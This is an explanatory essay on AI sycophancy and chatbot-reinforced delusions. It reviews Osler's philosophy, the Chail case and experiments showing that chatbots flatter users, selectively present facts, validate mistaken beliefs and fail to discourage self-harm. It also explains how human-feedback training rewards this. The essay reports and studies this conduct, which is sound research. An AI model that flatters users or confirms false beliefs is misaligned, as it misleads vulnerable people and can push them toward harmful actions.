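Osler also thinks a human confidant might eventually express concern or set boundaries. She imagines a man with a growing hatred of women, whose AI companion helps him justify his grievances when a person might have told him to stop. This contrast holds better for friends and relatives than for extremists. A forum devoted to those grievances would probably not object to them, and a cult tends to discourage its members from doubting its beliefs.

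The most interesting difference she identifies is that the user is always at the centre of a conversation with a chatbot. In a cult, the leader is at the centre, and a newcomer has to learn someone else's doctrine. On a forum about a stolen election, each member is one voice among hundreds. A conversation with a chatbot can be entirely about the user's own mission, gift or mother. A chatbot can therefore keep someone company in a belief that is too private to attract human followers. No cult would form around one family's imaginary vault in Switzerland, and no forum would discuss it for long.

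Even people who reinforce someone's distorted beliefs have their own connection to the world. A cult member, for example, may have a job, family outside the cult or a memory of a failed prophecy, any of which might give them a reason to stop agreeing. A chatbot has no life outside the conversation. In the University of Exeter press release, Osler says that AI systems lack the experience and social ties they would need to know when to go along with a user and when to push back.

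Osler's comparison with cults supports the conclusion that a chatbot makes it much easier to find company for a false belief. That doesn't make a chatbot worse than a cult overall, because a cult can house its members, choose their friends and punish them for leaving, and an app can't. According to Nautilus's headline, readers are more likely to develop AI psychosis than to join a cult, but the interview contains no figures for either.

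### If it is a fiction, why does its agreement count?

Sweeney, Krueger and Roberts suggest that talking to an AI companion is make-believe. This easily explains why users feel comforted or loved, just as an audience may weep for Cordelia in *King Lear*. It is harder to see how make-believe could make users surer of a fact. Nobody leaves the theatre with a new opinion of their own father because a character endorsed it, so if talking to a companion is make-believe, its agreement ought to be equally harmless.

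The objection assumes that users stay in one frame of mind, but they may not. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the Utrecht philosopher Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, from a company's sales talk to a bizarre delusion. In what he calls imaginative affirmation, a user imagines that the chatbot has feelings because this makes the conversation more enjoyable. Such a user can still believe that it has none, and doesn't rely on the fantasy when making plans. If every user were like this, Osler would have little reason to worry.

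Peters's list also includes the "in-between belief", in which a person sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but has some automatic reactions that suggest otherwise. The mismatch can also be reversed, as when someone denies that a chatbot has any feelings but feels guilty about insulting it. This seems closer than either full belief or pure pretence to what Osler means by a quasi-Other.

Chail moved between these attitudes within days. On 18 December he suggested to Sarai that its love was only programming, and asked how much of it had been a lie. Sarai's reply included "I'm a robot through and through". The next day Sarai told him that their love was real, and he carried on. Three psychiatrists gave evidence about his state of mind. Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought Chail was not psychotic and always knew he was dealing with AI. Dr Hafferty, who had treated him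 at Broadmoor hospital, argued that he tested reality but did not accept the results. Mr Justice Hilliard found Hafferty's argument more persuasive, since Chail still expected to be united with Sarai after death.

Perhaps a better reply to the objection is that only the speaker is fictional. Unlike Cordelia, who talks about Lear, a companion chatbot talks about real people, such as the user's father, and the user can follow its advice about them. Make-believe agreement could therefore affect a real belief, but finding out whether it does would take experiments on how agreement changes what people think.

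Surveys suggest that the fictional view may not describe most people. Peters cites two, by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) and Kang and colleagues (2025), in which a majority of participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, meaning that it had subjective experience. Osler assumes that most people don't see chatbots this way. If she is wrong, her argument may become stronger, because people presumably give more weight to agreement from something they believe has a mind.

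These results need some caution because, according to Peters, the studies relied entirely on self-reports, and some participants may have given the answer that seemed expected. News stories regularly describe chatbots as understanding or wanting things, so "yes" can look like the right answer. Some participants may also have wanted to show enthusiasm for the technology. A person who ticks a box saying ChatGPT is conscious won't necessarily treat it as a conscious being the next day.

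The majority who see a mind in a chatbot don't necessarily see a friend. Someone might think that ChatGPT has some faint experience but use it only for spreadsheets, while someone else might call a Replika their best friend and be certain that it feels nothing. Still, the two attitudes seem to be related. In research by Guingrich and Graziano that Peters describes, people who rated their Replika as more conscious and humanlike also viewed it more positively. This is a correlation, so people may come to see a mind in a companion because they already like it.

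Peters also cites a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. A companion can therefore do some of what human company does, whatever people think it is. But the study is only evidence that companions can comfort people, and Osler's argument also needs them to be convincing.

### An other with no point of view

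It is odd to call a chatbot an other, even a "quasi" one, if it has no view of its own. Nielsen and Osler address this problem in their May 2026 paper by drawing on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl held that people experience the world as real and objective partly because other people perceive it too. When two people stand on opposite sides of a table, each can see something the other can't, and either can correct the other's mistakes. Their agreement is evidence that they are right because each has a separate view of the table.

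Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot is not a genuine other. It doesn't live in the world or have anything at stake there, and its replies follow what the user has typed, so it offers no separate view. But users respond to it as though it shared their situation before they have had time to reflect, and its agreement can therefore still shape what feels real to them. Nielsen and Osler call this relationship "pseudo-intersubjective" because it feels like contact with another person's perspective but isn't.

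This also clarifies the comparison with cults. Nielsen and Osler argue that in a conspiracy group, a real community shares the odd belief, whereas a chatbot user has only a "self-world", a private world that feels shared.

Nielsen and Osler think that months of such conversation could lead to what they call existential drift, a gradual change in what seems real and ordinary to a person. This goes deeper than picking up a few false beliefs. Some people might notice a growing tension between the world they share with their companion and the one around them. Others might notice nothing, because feeling understood hides the loneliness that would normally warn them that they were losing touch. Nielsen and Osler acknowledge that this is speculative, that drift can happen without AI and isn't always a sign of illness, and that for most users a chatbot is only one voice among many.

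But their claim that a chatbot has no perspective is too sweeping. Osler accepts that chatbots draw on a shared body of human writing. If a user is wrong about caffeine, a chatbot can contradict them using evidence that the user had no part in producing, so it has at least a second-hand view of the world. It has no such evidence about the vault in Switzerland. The "self-world" therefore describes conversations about private life better than conversations about science or politics.

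A human friend who has heard only one side of a divorce will also probably agree with that side, and the agreement is weak evidence. But the friend, unlike a chatbot, might run into the former husband at a party or remember how the couple behaved on holiday.

### A madness shared by two

The closest human parallel may be *folie à deux*, or "madness of two", which the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described in the nineteenth century. In the classic form, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who was not psychotic before. The pair are often cut off from anyone who might disagree. The main diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder, but Dohnány and colleagues revived the idea in 2025, using "technological folie à deux" to describe a feedback loop in which the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies strengthen each other. They also simulated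 this loop on a computer.

Nielsen and Osler reject the comparison. They argue that treating the chatbot as the partner who passes on the delusion implies that a program can be psychotic. The comparison also doesn't fit Lasègue and Falret's distinction between the "insanity" of the first person and the mere "absurdity" of the second, because the AI is not insane and the user may be much more than absurd. Their criticism about psychotic programs is a little unfair, because, as Brosnahan and Lipińska point out, Dohnány and colleagues used words like "belief" only to describe how the system behaves. The direction of influence is a further problem. Chail brought his beliefs to Sarai, so in his case the chatbot would have to be the one that had taken on the delusion.

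Brosnahan and Lipińska keep the phrase as *folie à deux technologique*, but give it another meaning. In their view, the user and the chatbot don't share a belief, since the chatbot has none. Their exchange has the form of a relationship, but only the user believes or feels anything, while the chatbot produces fluent replies. On this account, the user's central mistake is to take the conversation's steady flow of apt replies as a sign that somebody is there.

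They use the term "ontological dissonance" for the conflict between the impression that the chatbot is a partner who understands and the fact that no such partner exists. Most people deal with this by treating the chatbot as a tool. For someone lonely or grieving, it can become a double bind, a term from 1950s psychiatry for a situation in which a person faces two incompatible demands and can't comfortably leave. The standard example is a child whose parent asks for a hug but stiffens when the child gives one. A user who is attached to a chatbot is in a similar position, because leaving feels like ending a relationship and staying means ignoring what they know about the chatbot.

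A user can reconcile a chatbot's apparent understanding with its disclaimers by inventing a story. In an exchange that Brosnahan and Lipińska present as typical, a user tells the chatbot that it understands them better than anyone, and it replies that it doesn't experience things as people do. The user suggests that it may be limited in what it can say. When the chatbot replies that it follows certain guidelines, the user concludes that someone is restricting it and takes each honest disclaimer as evidence of a hidden person. This would explain why reminding users that they are talking to a machine often fails to help.

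The account is less convincing about disagreement. Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that a chatbot's objections rarely have much effect because it risks nothing by objecting. A human partner who disagrees might get angry or leave, while a chatbot will be just as friendly in the next message. That may often be so, but Sarai had nothing at stake either, and Chail said he gave himself up because of what Sarai had told him about his purpose. The paper is a philosophical argument, like Osler's. It draws on a theory about how the brain's two hemispheres pay attention, but includes no measurements of chatbot users.

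The two accounts imply different remedies. If agreement causes most of the harm, as Osler's argument suggests, a companion that challenged its users more often should be safer, even if it kept its name and charm. If Brosnahan and Lipińska are right, such a companion would still encourage users to believe that somebody was there, and companies would do better to make the chatbot sound less like a person. Researchers could test the two accounts by giving some users a warm companion that often disagrees and others an impersonal program that agrees with everything.

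## Why does agreement make a belief feel more real?

Osler concludes that people's confidence in what they perceive depends heavily on other people seeming to perceive it too. When she hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner about it, in case it is her tinnitus getting worse. If someone denied seeing the mug in front of her, she would have to doubt either her own eyes or whether the two of them could understand each other at all.

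Osler points out that even someone fairly confident in their interpretation of an argument with a colleague can become less sure when a friend flatly rejects it. A couple who piece together a memory also come away with a shared sense that it happened that way. If both have the same false memory, each makes the other more sure of it.

The other person can check the belief better in some of these examples than in others. The partner can listen for the ringing, but the friend has heard only one side of the argument. Like the friend, a chatbot usually has only the user's account, unless the user sends it a photo or a recording. Humans and chatbots therefore differ most for noises and mugs, and much less for quarrels, which people are more likely to discuss with a chatbot.

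### Other people in perception and memory

Husserl thought that other people make the world seem objective even to someone who is alone, which is a stronger claim than Osler's everyday examples require. Nielsen and Osler quote his description of the "lifeworld", his term for the familiar world people live in before they theorise about it, as "the world for us all". Someone alone in a room with a chair assumes that anyone else who came in would see it too, and people only ask "Do you see that?" when something has made them doubt this.

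Psychologists have tested whether other people's reports change what someone says they saw or remember. The broader claim that agreement makes a belief feel more real would be hard to test in an experiment.

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked American students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On their own, they were wrong less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room, all of them working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, the students went along with it on 36.8% of trials. Students erred only 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, compared with 31.8% when three people did. When one other person gave the right answer, the group's influence fell to about a quarter of what it had been.

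Asch's result with the partner seems the most relevant to AI companions. Someone whose whole family rejects a belief may find it easier to keep believing it with one ally, and a chatbot can always be that ally. But Asch's partner was right about the lines. Some students also admitted going along with the group without believing it, so the experiment is better evidence about what people will say than about what seems real to them.

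Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, came closer to measuring private belief. The two people in each pair watched different films of the same event, shot from different angles so that each film contained details missing from the other. The participants thought they had seen the same film. After the pairs talked it over, each person recalled the event alone, and 71% of those who had discussed it reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner.

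The psychologist E. Tory Higgins and others have studied "shared reality", the experience of having the same view of something as another person. In a typical experiment, people describe a stranger to a listener who they know likes or dislikes him. They slant the description to suit the listener, and later they remember the stranger with the same slant. This supports Osler only indirectly, because the speaker in these experiments adjusts to the listener, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adjusts to the speaker.

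### How much should agreement count?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is trying to get them sacked. They tell a friend, who agrees. How much surer they should become depends on how often the friend would have agreed if the suspicion were false.

Say the friend agrees 80% of the time when such a suspicion is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Out of 100 people with this suspicion, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. The friend would agree with 16 of the 20 who are right and 16 of the 80 who are wrong. So half of the people who hear "yes" are right, and their confidence should rise from 20% to 50%.

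A chatbot that agrees 95% of the time when the suspicion is true and 90% of the time when it is false would agree with 19 of the 20 and 72 of the 80. Only 19 of those 91 people are right, so the belief should rise to about 21%. Bayes's rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds after agreement = odds before × (rate of agreement if true ÷ rate of agreement if false)

The friend multiplies the odds by 4 and the chatbot by about 1.06.

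| Source | Agrees if true | Agrees if false | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Chatbot | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |

For this chatbot, disagreement is much more informative than agreement, but the user will rarely get it.

Suppose the user asks the chatbot three times, gets three agreeable replies, and treats them as the opinions of three independent friends. The odds start at 1 to 4 and quadruple with each reply, ending at 16 to 1, so the user is 94% sure. At the chatbot's true rates of agreement, even three independent replies would justify only about 23% confidence, and replies from the same program to the same story aren't really independent.

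Treating a chatbot's repeated agreement like agreement from several friends would mislead most people who hold a false suspicion. If a chatbot agreed with 90% of false suspicions and its replies varied independently, it would agree three times in a row with 73% of the people who hold one. Three friends who judged independently would all agree with fewer than 1% of them. These rates are invented, and real friends can also flatter or, if they have all heard the same one-sided story, fail to judge independently.

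Osler argues that a chatbot combines technological authority with social affirmation, which suggests why users might make this mistake. The chatbot's polished prose and apparent expertise make it seem objective, while its conversational manner makes it seem like someone on the user's side. People usually get these from different sources. Someone in a dispute with a colleague might read about employment law in an encyclopaedia, which won't mention the colleague, and get support from a friend who may not know any employment law. If a source seems both knowledgeable and impartial, the user may assume that it agrees only with good reason, and so give its agreement at least as much weight as a friend's.

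A written chat log makes double counting easier, and Osler thinks it can serve as proof of someone's agreement. A friend's spoken "I suppose so" is easily forgotten, and the friend can take it back the next day, but a saved reply stays as emphatic as when it was written. However, the log also preserves the leading questions that produced the reply, so it could help a user who has begun to doubt the belief.

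### Could a perfect reasoner avoid this?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning more carefully would help, using a simulated user who always follows Bayes's rule. The user starts out 50% confident that, for example, vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation.

In each round, the user states an opinion. The more strongly they believe the answer is "safe", the more likely they are to say so. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. If it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just gave, even if it has to invent it. The user then updates their belief, and the next round begins. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra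 and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy, from never sycophantic to always sycophantic. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which they called a catastrophic delusional spiral.

At first the user assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Spirals were very rare when it was, but when it was always sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the falsehood, because the replies contained no information and only pushed users further towards the opinion they had first expressed. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. Falsehood alone doesn't explain the result, because a chatbot that made random false claims did less harm than one that tailored its claims to the user.

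This ideal user updates correctly, but on a false assumption about the chatbot, much like the person who mistakes three replies for three friends. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its replies. Spirals became far less common, but they were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they became rarer because the user could more easily recognize the sycophancy.

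Making the chatbot tell only the truth didn't eliminate spirals either, because it could still choose which facts to mention. For an informed user, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that lied. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

Bayes's rule also limits how often an informed user can be misled. Someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave can become 99% sure of a falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The paper's title is accurate but a little alarming, because large effects require a user who misunderstands the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users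 is still a million people". Their simulated user also has no friends, books or other evidence to turn to, so the model describes an isolated person better than a typical one.

### Growing surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model and then tested it on people. In the model, a user guesses at a pattern and the chatbot supplies examples that fit the guess, instead of examples from the world. The user treats these examples as new evidence. Averaged over many users, belief in each possible pattern does not change, so the group learns nothing, but each user becomes increasingly certain of the guess they happened to make.

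The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something too specific, such as "numbers going up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, 557 people stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Batista and Griffiths varied the chatbot's instructions.

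| Numbers the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever the chatbot gave by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random even numbers were five times as likely to find the rule, and most of the others finished more confident in a wrong answer or only somewhat less confident in it. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to give. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so flattery showed no sign of doing more harm than the default chatbot's choice of examples.

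Confidence rose without anyone needing to feel befriended, which is a problem for the social half of Osler's argument. A program that printed a list of confirming numbers might have had the same effect. The puzzle is also very different from the beliefs people hold in real life, since it took a typical participant about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer. Among participants who saw random numbers, 16.1% dropped out before the final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones, so the exact size of the fall in confidence is uncertain.

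### Agreement about real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied conflicts between people, which are closer to what users tell a companion. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The participants then read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum.

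In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

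Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
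| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average with a sycophantic reply minus the average with a critical one. One point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for a short conversation about a real quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

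The second experiment comes close to testing whether a chatbot's agreement influences people as much as a person's does. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all of the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but agreement influenced both groups, and the label made no significant difference to how much. This weakens the objection that users will discount a chatbot's flattery.

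Other results from these experiments fit Osler's argument less well. A warm, chatty style had no significant effect on people's judgments of the conflict. If people were mainly persuaded by the impression of a friendly companion, the warm replies and the "human" ones should have been more persuasive. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, a friendly tone did make wrong answers more persuasive, so the evidence on warmth is mixed. Agreement had more effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, which supports the idea of technological authority, though we can infer little about months with a companion like Sarai from a single reply by a stranger.

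The experiments also compared agreement only with criticism. Nobody thought about their conflict without advice, so some of the gap may exist because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

### Agreement about politics and money

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a condition. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more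 extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Rathje and colleagues also found that a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided selection of facts accounted for the changes in extremity and certainty, while its validation of the user accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the number puzzle and suggests that feeling supported may bring people back to a chatbot while one-sided information changes their minds. Osler could reply that the feeling of support still matters, because people who enjoy talking to a chatbot will have more conversations with it.

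Detail also adds to a chatbot's authority. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. They varied how many facts, figures and sources the response contained and how confident it sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses could still change how sure people were, but were less likely to make them switch sides.

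The main evidence against the worry about sycophancy comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of thirty, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked to a chatbot or didn't. This allowed the researchers to compare AI advice with no advice, which Cheng and colleagues could not do.

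Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people and offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved their choices away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic reduced the benefit, but still didn't leave people significantly further apart than those who had no chat.

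Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. Participants who used it also became more confident in their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer and 0.12 on the others. Greater confidence therefore doesn't always mean entrenchment, since these participants became surer while moving away from their first idea. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

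These results are compatible. A chatbot can provide information about investment and probability that most users lack, so even a flattering answer can teach them something. When the subject is a quarrel or a suspicion about a colleague, the chatbot can add little to the user's own story, so there is less information to offset its flattery. The economic tasks are therefore reassuring about decisions where outside knowledge helps, but offer little reassurance about private beliefs like the one about the vault.

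These studies provide even less evidence about delusions. All of them tested members of the general public, not psychiatric patients, in short sessions on subjects that reasonable people disagree about. A shift of one point on a seven-point scale after a conversation about a quarrel is good evidence that agreement influences people, but it doesn't show that the effect accumulates over months or that anyone would come to believe something bizarre.

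### From belief to action

Psychiatrists have long noticed that many patients with delusions don't act on them. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who coined the word "schizophrenia", remarked that none of the patients who believed they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers described such patients as living in two worlds at once, their psychosis and ordinary life. They may be unshakeable in their delusions while generally behaving as ordinary life requires.

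Osler asks whether an AI companion could close this gap. If someone else appears to share a delusion, it might no longer seem confined to a private world, so acting on it in the shared world could start to make sense. Her example is Chail, who acted on his. She rightly calls the idea speculative. Chail's plan predated Sarai, so his case can show at most that a companion helped him go through with it.

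The circumstances of Bleuler's patients help explain his observation. Those who believed they were generals were in a psychiatric hospital and had no army to command, whereas someone who believes that a neighbour is poisoning them can refuse food or move house. People acted on delusions long before chatbots existed, so a single case can't show whether validation makes this more likely. Researchers would have to compare patients with similar delusions who did and didn't discuss them with a chatbot, and allow for the possibility that people already preparing to act are more likely to seek encouragement.

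An AI companion might also affect action more directly, by helping with practical details. A reply that tells someone how to get somewhere, or assures them that a plan is still feasible, could influence what they do even if it didn't strengthen their belief. Osler's shared-reality explanation would not be needed to account for that influence.

### Epistemic and existential drift

The beliefs discussed so far are ones a person could write down and rate from 0 to 100. Nielsen and Osler think something can change that such ratings would miss. They begin with "epistemic drift", a term that Morrin and colleagues introduced in *Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026 for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge. A user might come to trust the chatbot over outside sources, or regard the theory they have built with it as more reliable than the consensus. Another user might lose interest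 in mainstream knowledge because it no longer seems relevant.

Nielsen and Osler argue that existential drift, the change in what seems real and ordinary, needn't involve any delusional belief. For instance, someone might start to feel that chance meetings are full of meaning, and that friends who see nothing in them are missing the obvious, before having any theory about who arranged the meetings. If a theory came later, it would seem to fit the world as they already experienced it.

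Nielsen and Osler don't equate existential drift with psychosis. In psychosis, as they describe it, a person can no longer step back from their own perspective and recognise how odd it would look to others. Someone undergoing drift may still be able to do so, although Nielsen and Osler admit that the boundary is hard to draw in severe cases. They also expect that drift would develop into psychosis only in someone with other vulnerabilities.

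The idea fits Husserl's account of perception, and it might explain why arguing with a deluded person about the facts often achieves so little. But no direct evidence supports it yet, and it will be difficult to test. A user whose sense of reality has shifted will probably state unusual beliefs, which researchers could explain as epistemic drift alone. To show that the sense of reality shifts first, they would need to follow heavy users over time and find people for whom ordinary life had begun to seem strange or unreal while their answers to factual questions stayed the same.

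## Why do chatbots agree and elaborate, and can this be reduced?

A chatbot that goes along with a false story about a hidden inheritance probably does so because its training made it sycophantic, or because it has no way of knowing that the story is false. A company can retrain a chatbot to be less sycophantic, but retraining won't give it the facts about the user's family that it would need to check the story.

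### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. At that stage it can continue a conversation but isn't a very useful assistant, so companies train it further on people's judgments, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

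Training a chatbot on human ratings can produce flattery without anyone asking for it. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister. One reply takes the user's side, and another suggests that the sister may have had a point. A rater who has never met the sister can only judge which reply seems kinder or more helpful. If 60% of raters prefer the supportive reply, the reward model will score it a little higher.

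Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. In a standard mathematical version of the method, the chatbot's odds of giving the supportive reply change like this:

odds after training = odds before training × (odds that a rater prefers it)^k

The exponent k is large if the company trains hard for a high score, and small if it keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training, the results are:

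| k | Chance of the supportive reply after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

With k at 10, a chatbot trained on raters who disagreed 60 to 40 takes the user's side almost every time. These figures are invented, and raters care about more than support. They can look up the capital of France and mark down a reply that gets it wrong, but they can't check claims about the sister this way. The pull towards agreement is therefore probably strongest in conversations about private life.

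Ratings can also reward elaboration. Someone who asks how to recover an inheritance wants steps to follow, and a rater will probably prefer a detailed plan to a short reply that casts doubt on the premise. Once the chatbot has treated the vault as real, being helpful means adding details to the story.

OpenAI's best-known mistake of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, which it released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who rates a reply straight away can report how it made them feel, but doesn't yet know whether its advice was good.

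### What memory adds

A chatbot generates each reply from text that includes the latest message, the conversation so far and, if a memory feature is on, details saved from earlier conversations. Osler quotes OpenAI's promise that new conversations build on what ChatGPT "already knows about you". But this may only be what the user once told it, for example that their sister is controlling.

Osler adds that users can unwittingly "train" a chatbot through what they tell it and what they leave out. Someone who spends several weeks telling a chatbot about a break-up may mention every unkind thing their partner did but few that they did themselves. The model doesn't change, but its replies increasingly fit the user's version of events.

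The closest evidence comes from *DelusionEval*, in which Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models parts of real conversations where users had become delusional, and recorded the models' replies. They also varied how much of the earlier conversation one model, GPT-5.4, received. After allowing for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, they found that 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points. Replies that expressed a bond with the user became about 6 points more common, and replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points rarer. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies to users with suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

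The amount of context had no clear effect on the behaviours that Moore and colleagues classed as sycophantic, such as praising the user. A chatbot can therefore become more likely to go along with a delusion without becoming more flattering. The test didn't include memory features, but they might have a similar effect, since they also give the model more of the user's history.

### Does a warmer chatbot make more mistakes?

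Companies also train chatbots to sound kind, and this can make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this in GPT-4o and four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to be warmer, while trying to preserve the content, and trained each model on the results. They then tested the original and warm models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

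The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the increase depended on what else the user's message contained. In some versions of the message, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London.

| Message to the model | Extra errors by the warm model |
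|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with a wrong answer suggested by the user | 11.0 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 points |

This pattern is worrying for companions, because sad people with mistaken beliefs are among those most likely to confide in one.

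Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, and the error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower, so further training alone doesn't make a model less accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the gap in error rates.

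The experiments by Cheng, Yazan and their colleagues changed the tone of replies while keeping the content much the same, and found mixed effects on users. Ibrahim and colleagues show that training a chatbot to be warm can also change the content of its replies. A friendly chatbot might therefore mislead people even if friendly wording alone doesn't persuade them. However, the five models Ibrahim and colleagues studied are old by the standards of late 2026, and the questions all had answers the researchers could check.

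### What a chatbot can't check

Even without sycophancy, a chatbot would depend on what users say about their own lives. Osler argues that a company can't easily fix this because much of everyday life leaves no electronic record, and much of what people say about it is interpretation.

The lack of records may become less of a problem. Users can already connect some chatbots to a calendar or an inbox, which would show whether they have a presentation tomorrow. But a message from the user's sister saying "Fine, do what you want" wouldn't show whether she was furious or just busy. Two reasonable people might hear a recording of the whole argument and still disagree about who was at fault.

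Osler told Nautilus that a chatbot has to take some of what she says at face value, because "otherwise it's useless". If she told Claude she was nervous about a presentation, she wouldn't want it to ask whether she was sure or had checked her calendar. She doesn't see how anyone could design a failsafe for people's beliefs about their own lives.

She is right that constant doubt would make a chatbot useless, but her example is an easy one. Someone nervous about a presentation is the best authority on her own nerves, and it would hardly matter if she had the wrong day. A friend would probably just wish her luck. If she said that her mother was hiding a fortune, the same friend might ask what made her think so. A chatbot that knows nothing about the mother may not be able to correct the claim, but it can ask the same question. It can also make its advice conditional, and start with how to find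 out whether the vault exists.

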